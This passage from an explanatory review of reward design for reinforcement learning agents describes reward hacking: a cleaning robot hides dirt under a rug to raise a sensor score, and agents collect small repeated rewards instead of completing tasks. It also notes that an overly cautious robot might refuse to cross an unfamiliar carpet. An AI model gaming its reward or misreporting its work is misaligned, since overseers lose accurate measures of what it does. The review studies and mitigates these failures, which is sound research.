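In a finite environment, a large enough fixed penalty leads to the same policies as a limit of zero, provided the agent can meet that limit. But it is hard to know how large the penalty must be. A penalty of 5 fails if the detour takes six extra steps, whereas a limit of zero protects the vase however long the detour is. This is an advantage only if Alice would want the robot to walk for an hour to save a vase.

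*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) simulates a robot on a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot can vacuum up a patch and carry it to the bin, or hide it under a rug. A sensor counts the squares that do not look dirty, so both methods raise the count, but the true objective counts only dirt delivered to the bin.

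| Robot | Final sensor score | Patches delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Script that hides dirt (20 layouts) | 24.0 | 0 |
| Script that delivers dirt (20 layouts) | 23.9 | 3.6 |
| Trained on the sensor score (one layout) | 23 | 0 |
| Trained with the revised reward (one layout) | 23 | 2 |

The two scripts tie almost exactly, and the robot trained on the sensor score hid two patches and delivered none. To revise the reward, Osei defined a cost of 1 each time the robot covers dirt, plus 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Every patch that has disappeared from the sensor's view is under a rug, in the bin or still inside the robot, so

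gain in sensor score = patches delivered + cost

Subtracting the cost once would therefore give the true objective. Osei subtracted it twice, so hiding a patch loses 1 overall, leaving it alone earns 0 and delivering it earns 1. The retrained robot hid no patches and delivered two.

Although Osei calls this constrained reinforcement learning, the robot was trained with a fixed penalty rather than a limit. It also learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of every training batch. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's performance fell back towards that of the original. So correcting the reward alone was probably not enough. Hiding dirt takes one action, while delivering it takes a long sequence that the robot is unlikely to discover by chance.

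The retrained robot had a cost of 1 without hiding anything, which means it ended the episode with undelivered dirt, although Osei describes its policy as free of this behaviour. Osei also reports sensor score gains of 2 and 3 for the two trained robots, which can't both be right if both robots started from the same layout and finished at 23.

A true limit would offer a stronger guarantee. If something prevents the cost from exceeding K in any episode, then

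patches delivered ≥ gain in sensor score − K

This guarantee holds every time, not just on average. With K = 1, a robot that raises the sensor score by 4 must have delivered at least three patches. Osei proves this but does not train a robot under such a limit. The guarantee does not ensure that the robot is useful, since a robot that never moves also satisfies it. It also depends on a cost that accounts for every way of fooling the sensor, which is much easier to define on a small grid than in a real house.

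### Requiring a margin

Breaking a tie by a tiny amount may not change much in practice. Suppose the designer in the vase room adds a penalty of 0.1 for breaking the vase, and both routes take four steps. The vase-breaking route now earns 5.9 and the careful route earns 6, so a careful robot stays ahead only if it gives up in less than 1% of episodes. With a penalty of 5, it can give up in almost half of them. The designer can therefore start from the least reliable robot that should still win and work out the margin it needs:

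return of the careful route ≥ return of the vase-breaking route + margin

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) gives a general framework for such requirements. The designer defines a set of acceptable reward functions and picks the most informative one, meaning the one that best helps the agent learn. The framework's other goals are interpretability, so that people can understand and check the reward, and invariance, which protects the original task.

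Devidze describes two forms of invariance. The weaker requires any policy that is best under the new reward to be best under the original as well, and the stronger requires the set of best policies to stay the same. If the careful route and the vase-breaking route both take four steps, adding a penalty for breaking the vase satisfies only the weaker requirement, because the careful route was already one of the best policies but the vase-breaking route no longer is. A designer who wants to break a tie between best policies should therefore use the weaker requirement.

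Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, turn the margin into a calculation. The designer specifies the desired action a⁺ in every state, and a program looks for the rewards that make δ as large as possible while satisfying

Q(s, a⁺) ≥ Q(s, a) + δ for every state s and every other action a

Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the desired policy. Because that policy is fixed, Q is a weighted sum of the rewards, so standard linear programming can find the rewards. The program also limits every reward to between −1 and 1, because scaling up all the rewards would otherwise increase δ without limit.

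This calculation can also reveal missing features. Setting every reward to 0 always gives δ = 0. If the program can't find a larger δ, no reward built from the available features makes the desired action strictly best everywhere. This would happen in the vase room if the features covered only steps and the door.

The margin in each state is called the action gap, and a small one can slow learning. In an example from Sowerby and colleagues, an agent moves along a row of 60 squares with the goal at one end and a discount factor of 0.95. At the far end, the agent is 59 moves from the goal, so a reward of 1 for reaching it is worth 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485. Wasting one move reduces this by 5%, or 0.0024. If the agent instead receives a penalty of 1 per step, wasting a move adds one more penalty at the end of the journey, worth 0.0485 after discounting.

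| Reward | Smallest action gap |
|---|---|
| 1 at the goal | 0.0024 |
| −1 per step | 0.0485 |
| Both | 0.0509 |

All three rewards make the same policy optimal, but the agent learned much faster with either of the last two. On a standard grid with a goal and a lava square, Sowerby and colleagues compared a textbook reward with one from their program, which also sought rewards that work with less planning ahead. Over 100,000 steps, the agent's preferred action was the desired one 88,364 times with the program's reward and 83,666 times with the textbook reward.

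Adding more rewards does not always widen the gaps. When Sowerby and colleagues added 19 subgoals to the row of squares and gave them all the same reward, the agent learned more slowly than with no subgoals. Rewards that increased towards the goal worked much better.

The method requires the designer to know the right action in every state, which is realistic on a small grid but not for most robots or language models. It also has to make either the left or the right route around the vase worse, even if the designer considers them equally good. A designer can keep such harmless ties by requiring margins only between behaviours whose difference matters.

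## Searching for a better reward or learning one

A designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase only if they know that the reward leaves the vase out. Often nobody knows what a reward leaves out until an agent has trained on it. The designer then has to search for a better reward function or learn one from people's judgements.

### Trial and error

Most designers adjust the reward by hand until the trained agent behaves well. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experienced practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

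Booth and colleagues returned to Singh and colleagues' grid with the hungry and thirsty animal to test how well such rewards carry over to other algorithms. The score is the number of steps the animal spends without hunger. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions, ten times each, and ranked the functions by score. They then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the functions again.

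The rankings were almost unrelated, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. Agents trained on one of the functions spent about 94,000 of their 400,000 training steps without hunger when the discount factor was 0.8, but about 13,000 when it was 0.99. Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. In a test of 107 functions and four algorithms, the correlations ran from −0.08 to 0.25. Chance variation in the ten-run averages probably lowers these correlations somewhat, but it can't explain the largest gaps, which remained when Booth and colleagues repeated the training many more times. The results support Knox and colleagues' concern that trial and error can tailor a reward to one algorithm.

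They also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to solve the task, with a bonus for the best agents. The reward had to work wherever the food and water were. When these were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted rewards made the right behaviour optimal. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did.

Most participants had rated how good each state was, without considering how the ratings add up over time. One gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. The animal walks there hungry (2.7), eats for six steps (6) and walks back hungry and thirsty (−9), for a total of −0.3. If it stays at the water for the same 24 steps, it earns up to 7.2, so the best policy is never to eat. Another participant warned against giving a positive reward for being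 hungry but not thirsty, then submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state.

Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had abandoned a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a lenient test of overfitting, because a participant's final reward may have been the best one for the algorithm they chose.

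None of these failures came from a missing feature. Using the score itself as the reward, with 1 for every step without hunger, would have worked with any of the available algorithms, but 97% of participants added something to it. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one to define the task and one to help the agent learn, much as Singh and colleagues separated fitness from reward.

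### Automating the search

Language models can take over the writing and revising. The best-known system of this kind is Eureka, from 2023. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes how it works:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, then writes several reward functions as short programs.
2. A training algorithm trains a policy on each reward function.
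3. Eureka keeps the reward whose policy has the best task score.
4. The language model sees how each term of that reward changed during training and writes revised versions, which go back to step 2.

In one Eureka run, a language model wrote eight rewards for a robot arm that had to press a button. The resulting policies succeeded between 0% and 89% of the time. Eureka kept the best reward and prompted the model to revise it based on its terms for reaching, pressing and centring.

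Since this feedback consists only of numbers, it can't distinguish two policies that succeed equally often by different means. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (RDA), add a vision-language model, which can process images as well as text. RDA splits the instruction into subtasks. The model uses recordings of each policy to score every subtask from 0 to 1, and generates an explanation of the scores. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score, then revises both the subtasks and the reward.

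One instruction told a humanoid to stand behind a package, maintain contact and push it to a target. With rewards from Eureka or the benchmark's designers, the robot kicked or threw the package. An early RDA policy leaned on it with its torso. The vision-language model gave this policy 0.5 for placing both hands on the box and noted that the contact was weak. The revised reward multiplied the credit for moving the box by

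two-handed contact = min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact)

If the left hand scores 0.9 and the right hand 0.1, their average is 0.5 but their minimum is 0.1. Using the minimum means the robot gets little reward for pushing with one hand and none for pushing with its torso alone. The minimum acts as a gate, like the one Verma used for search agents, but a language model proposed this one after observing the failure.

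The table compares the methods on 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks. Alignment is a rating of how closely the robot followed the instruction, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Source of the reward | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's designers | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
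| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

On the package task, RDA reached full success early in the search, when its alignment was only 0.30. Alignment then rose to 0.68 while success stayed at its maximum, so success alone could not have guided this improvement. In a separate test on two tasks, adding visual analysis raised average alignment from 0.35 to 0.82.

However, the alignment ratings also came from a vision-language model, GPT-4.1, which was given videos much as GPT-5 was during the search. If both models miss the same kind of fault, the ratings will not reveal it.

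### Comparing the search methods

Researchers have proposed many variations on this loop, but usually tested them with different language models, tasks and amounts of training. In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced BIRD, a benchmark that puts these variations in one framework. The paper compares six methods on up to 21 simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing all the rewards. Five methods trained 40 policies per search, and the sixth, CARD, used about a tenth as much training.

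REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards and combines good ones, did best on three of the four sets of tasks, and RDA did best on the humanoid tasks. Otherwise, no method consistently beat another by a clear margin.

They also tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks, and only four clearly helped:

- judging each reward by the saved version of the policy that earned the most under that reward, instead of the final version
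- giving the language model a summary of the results
- using task success to score the candidates
- letting the language model see the last four turns of its conversation

Starting from RDA, the researchers tried 24 configurations on four robot-arm tasks. The resulting method, ERA-U, makes five additions to RDA. The language model outputs an explanation of each reward's intent along with the code, and the visual judge gives ratings on a continuous scale and receives measurements from the simulator. ERA-U also uses the best saved policy and keeps the previous reward unless a new one beats it. A second method, ERA-S, ranks candidates by the benchmark's reward or success measure instead of the visual ratings. ERA-S came first overall and ERA-U second, even when the researchers excluded the tasks they had used for development.

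These results show that the search finds rewards that train higher-scoring policies, but not that it recovers the benchmark's reward. For four methods, the researchers measured the EPIC distance between the best reward in each round and the benchmark's own. On the robot-arm tasks, the average distance rose slightly over five rounds for every method, and it had almost no correlation with the score. Since they sampled moves only from competent policies, the distance could also have missed differences on moves those policies don't make, as it did with the Mirage reward.

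### Differences that the evaluator misses

A search keeps whichever policy its evaluator scores highest, so a larger search does not help if the evaluator gives the good and bad behaviour the same score. Suppose a search trains 40 robots in the vase room, all of which reach the door, and each has a 10% chance of having learned to avoid the vase. The chance that at least one of them is careful is

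1 − 0.9⁴⁰ = 98.5%

But if the evaluator checks only whether the robot reaches the door, all 40 tie. A random choice among them picks a careful robot 10% of the time. If the evaluator gives a tiny bonus for speed and the careful route is longer, the search will pick a careful robot only if all of them are careful.

A visual judge could detect the broken vase, but some important differences are hard to see. RDA performed less consistently on the care and humanoid tasks in BIRD. The researchers suspect this is because success there depends on quantities such as contact force and forward speed. The visual judges received 20 evenly spaced frames from each recording, or one frame for every 50 steps of a 1,000-step episode. A dangerous push that lasts five steps has about a one in ten chance of appearing in at least one frame, and even then a still image might not show its force.

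The outcome can also be off camera. In the human study, a visual judge had scored clips in which the relevant part of the scene was out of view. The researchers noticed this only when they watched the clips themselves, then re-recorded them from better angles. They recommend giving visual judges the measurements needed to assess the task, such as speed when the task is about speed. This helps with known gaps in what the judge can see, but someone still has to decide which measurements matter. None of the methods, including the two new recipes, reliably produced behaviour that was both successful and natural on the care and humanoid tasks.

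### Feeding back a diagnosis

A score shows that a reward failed but not why. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) treat the problem as debugging. They found two common faults in rewards written by a language model. One was reward flooding, in which small repeated rewards outweigh the task. One such reward gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and completed the task only about 5% of the time. The other fault was misuse of the simulator, such as confusing the numbers that stand for different actions. More rarely, the added rewards were too weak to guide the agent.

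Their program trains an agent for 500 episodes, then applies simple rules:

| Result of the short run | Warning to the language model |
|---|---|
| Average reward above 0.5, success below 20% | The agent may be collecting extra rewards without completing the task |
| Average reward below 0.1, success below 10% | The extra rewards may be too weak |

A third rule, for stalled progress, needs more than 1,000 episodes, so it could not apply in these runs. The language model receives any warning along with its previous code, the success rate and the average reward, then revises the code. After up to three such rounds, a new agent trains on the final reward, for 3,000 episodes in the grid tasks. The next table shows average success rates for nine grid games, followed by two robot-arm tasks.

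| Task | No added reward | Language model, one attempt | With refinement | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| DoorKey, small | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey, large | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
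| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| MultiRoom | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| Reacher | 65.0% | 77.0% | 73.7% | 75.4% |
| FetchReach | 6.5% | 7.5% | 12.8% | 8.0% |

The large gains on DoorKey and KeyCorridor did not come mainly from the warnings. On KeyCorridor, success was 11.5% when the language model received only the numerical results, and 70.7% when the prompt also contained a fixed list of common faults to avoid. The warnings brought it to 86.7%, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

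Wang and colleagues then gave the one-attempt version the same list and a full description of the simulator. Across three language models and two tasks, refinement changed the success rate by −5.6 to +15.7 percentage points, and none of the six differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A designer should therefore start with clear instructions and a list of known faults, which use far fewer resources than repeated training.

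The warnings can also be wrong. Two tasks with simulated running and hopping robots had no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of 0 whatever the robot did. Because returns were far above 0.5, it warned of reward hacking in every round, and the language model removed useful terms. Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with one that follows the trend in returns. This stopped the false warnings but did not reliably improve the robots' performance.

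The rules compare reward with success, so they can't detect when two successful behaviours earn the same reward. A robot that breaks the vase but reaches the door every time has a 100% success rate, so the refinement ends at once.

### Learning a reward from preferences

A designer may find it easier to compare two outcomes than to write a reward function. Preference learning fits a reward function to these comparisons. It usually requires recordings of agents, including agents that behave badly, which can be expensive or dangerous to collect. In September 2026, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues introduced EARS (Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification), a method that needs no recordings.

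EARS starts by generating features. One language model plays a person with a stake in the task and another plays a facilitator. They discuss what people might want and discard anything they can't measure from the simulator's observations. They then write a short program to calculate each remaining feature and estimate the range of its total over an episode.

Next, EARS draws random totals from these ranges. Each list of totals is an imagined trajectory, which may not be physically possible. EARS looks for two trajectories whose ranking differs among the reward functions that fit the answers so far, asks which trajectory is better, and repeats. The two trajectories differ in at most two features to make them easier to compare.

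The vase room shows how this narrows down a weight. Suppose EARS knows that a step is worth −1 and the door 10, but only that the weight w on breaking the vase lies between −10 and 0. It compares the four-step route through the vase with a careful route that takes k extra steps:

return through the vase − return of the careful route = k + w

With k = 4, this difference could be anywhere from −6 to 4, so some candidate rewards are higher for breaking the vase and others for the careful route, which makes the question useful. If Alice chooses the careful route, w must be below −4. With k = 12, the difference lies between 2 and 12, so every candidate reward is higher for breaking the vase and her answer would add no information.

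When the answers contain no mistakes, EARS finds weights that satisfy

w · (Φ_preferred − Φ_other) ≥ ε

for every strict preference. Here w is the list of weights, Φ is a trajectory's list of feature totals and ε is a small positive number. When the answers may contain mistakes, it uses the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(return of A − return of B)))

A gap of 1 means the person chooses the better option 73% of the time, and a gap of 5 means 99.3%. EARS chooses the weights that make the observed answers most likely.

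Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS in three domains, with two true rewards in each. A language model answered the questions after reading a detailed description of the true reward. The scores are Trajectory Alignment Coefficients between the learned reward and the true one.

| Domain | Main concerns of the true reward | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic restrictions | Critical cases, strictness, stability, political cost | 0.32 |
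| Pandemic restrictions | Critical cases, strictness, stability | 0.71 |
| Insulin for diabetes | Health risk, insulin use | 0.84 |
| Insulin for diabetes | Financial cost, risk of death | 0.95 |
| Self-driving cars on a motorway | Speed, safe distances, smooth driving | 0.20 |
| Self-driving cars on a motorway | Average speed | 0.97 |

When a language model wrote the whole reward from the same descriptions, the scores were 0.21 and 0.84 for insulin and 0.17 and 1.00 for driving. EARS was much better on one of these rewards and about the same on the simplest one.

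The two pandemic rewards are identical except that one includes a political cost, a penalty for tightening restrictions while infections are very low. Adding it lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.32, which suggests that EARS captured this term poorly. Pan and colleagues' faulty reward for the same simulator left out the same term.

In another test, a program based on the true reward gave 2,000 answers with some random mistakes. The scores were 0.73 and 0.94 for the pandemic, 0.74 and 0.71 for insulin, and 0.90 for average speed on the motorway. These scores may be too favourable, because the researchers had fitted the program to the true reward's ranking of the same 500 trajectories they later used for grading. The language model's answers did not have this problem. No people answered questions in either test, so it is still unknown whether people can choose sensibly between imagined outcomes.

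### When the feature is missing

The choice of features matters a great deal. When EARS used the simulator's raw measurements instead of generated features, its scores for insulin fell from 0.74 to 0.44 and from 0.71 to 0.07.

If a feature is missing, no number of answers can make up for it. Suppose the only features in the vase room are the number of steps and whether the robot reaches the door. The careful and vase-breaking routes then both have the totals (4, 1), so EARS would treat them as the same outcome and never have Alice choose between them.

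If Alice watched recordings instead, she would choose the careful route every time. Each answer would then require

w · [(4, 1) − (4, 1)] = 0 ≥ ε

which is impossible for any weights. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted preference stays at 50% even after a thousand identical answers. A consistent preference that the reward can't explain is therefore a useful warning that a feature is missing.

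But the warning doesn't always appear. Suppose the careful route in the recordings takes five steps and the vase-breaking route takes four. Alice still prefers the careful one. The extra step is the only difference in the program's data, so the program gives steps a positive weight. The learned reward fits all of Alice's answers, but it rewards the robot for wasting time and still doesn't depend on whether the vase breaks. Asking Alice to compare a short careful route with a long careful one would expose the mistake.

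A neural network that learns from full recordings doesn't need a named vase feature, but its input must contain some information about the vase, and it needs enough comparisons to distinguish the vase from the other differences between the routes.

### Looking for cases where plausible rewards disagree

Designers often get a reward right only for the situations they have in mind, as many participants did with the easy layout of food and water. Booth and colleagues see this as support for inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. This method uses the written reward as evidence to estimate the true reward, meaning what the designer actually wants.

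Suppose a designer tests a reward in empty rooms and gives the vase no weight. Weights of 0, −5 and −500 would all produce the same behaviour in those rooms, so the designer's choice is no evidence for one over another. The robot then enters a room with a vase, where the careful route takes one extra step.

| Possible weight on the vase | Return through the vase | Return of the careful route |
|---|---|---|
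| 0 | 6 | 5 |
| −5 | 1 | 5 |
| −500 | −494 | 5 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally breaks the vase. A robot that considers all three possibilities can work out that the careful route loses at most 1 in reward, while the other could lose 499, so it can take the careful route or ask the designer. But a robot this cautious might also refuse to cross a new carpet, since the empty rooms gave no evidence about carpets either.

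The designer can also look for these cases before deployment. Booth and colleagues describe a method from He and Dragan (2021) that finds environments in which a reward encourages the wrong behaviour and shows them to the designer, who can then revise the reward. In the vase example, the informative rooms are those where the possible weights lead to different routes. In an empty room, all three weights lead to the same route. A vase with a one-step detour distinguishes 0 from −5 and −500, and a vase with a ten-step detour distinguishes −5 from −500.

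Showing the designer what the robot does can reveal faults that none of the candidate rewards cover. If the robot knocks over a lamp, the designer may notice even though no candidate has a term for lamps. The simulator has to contain a lamp, so it helps to test in rooms with more objects than the task needs.
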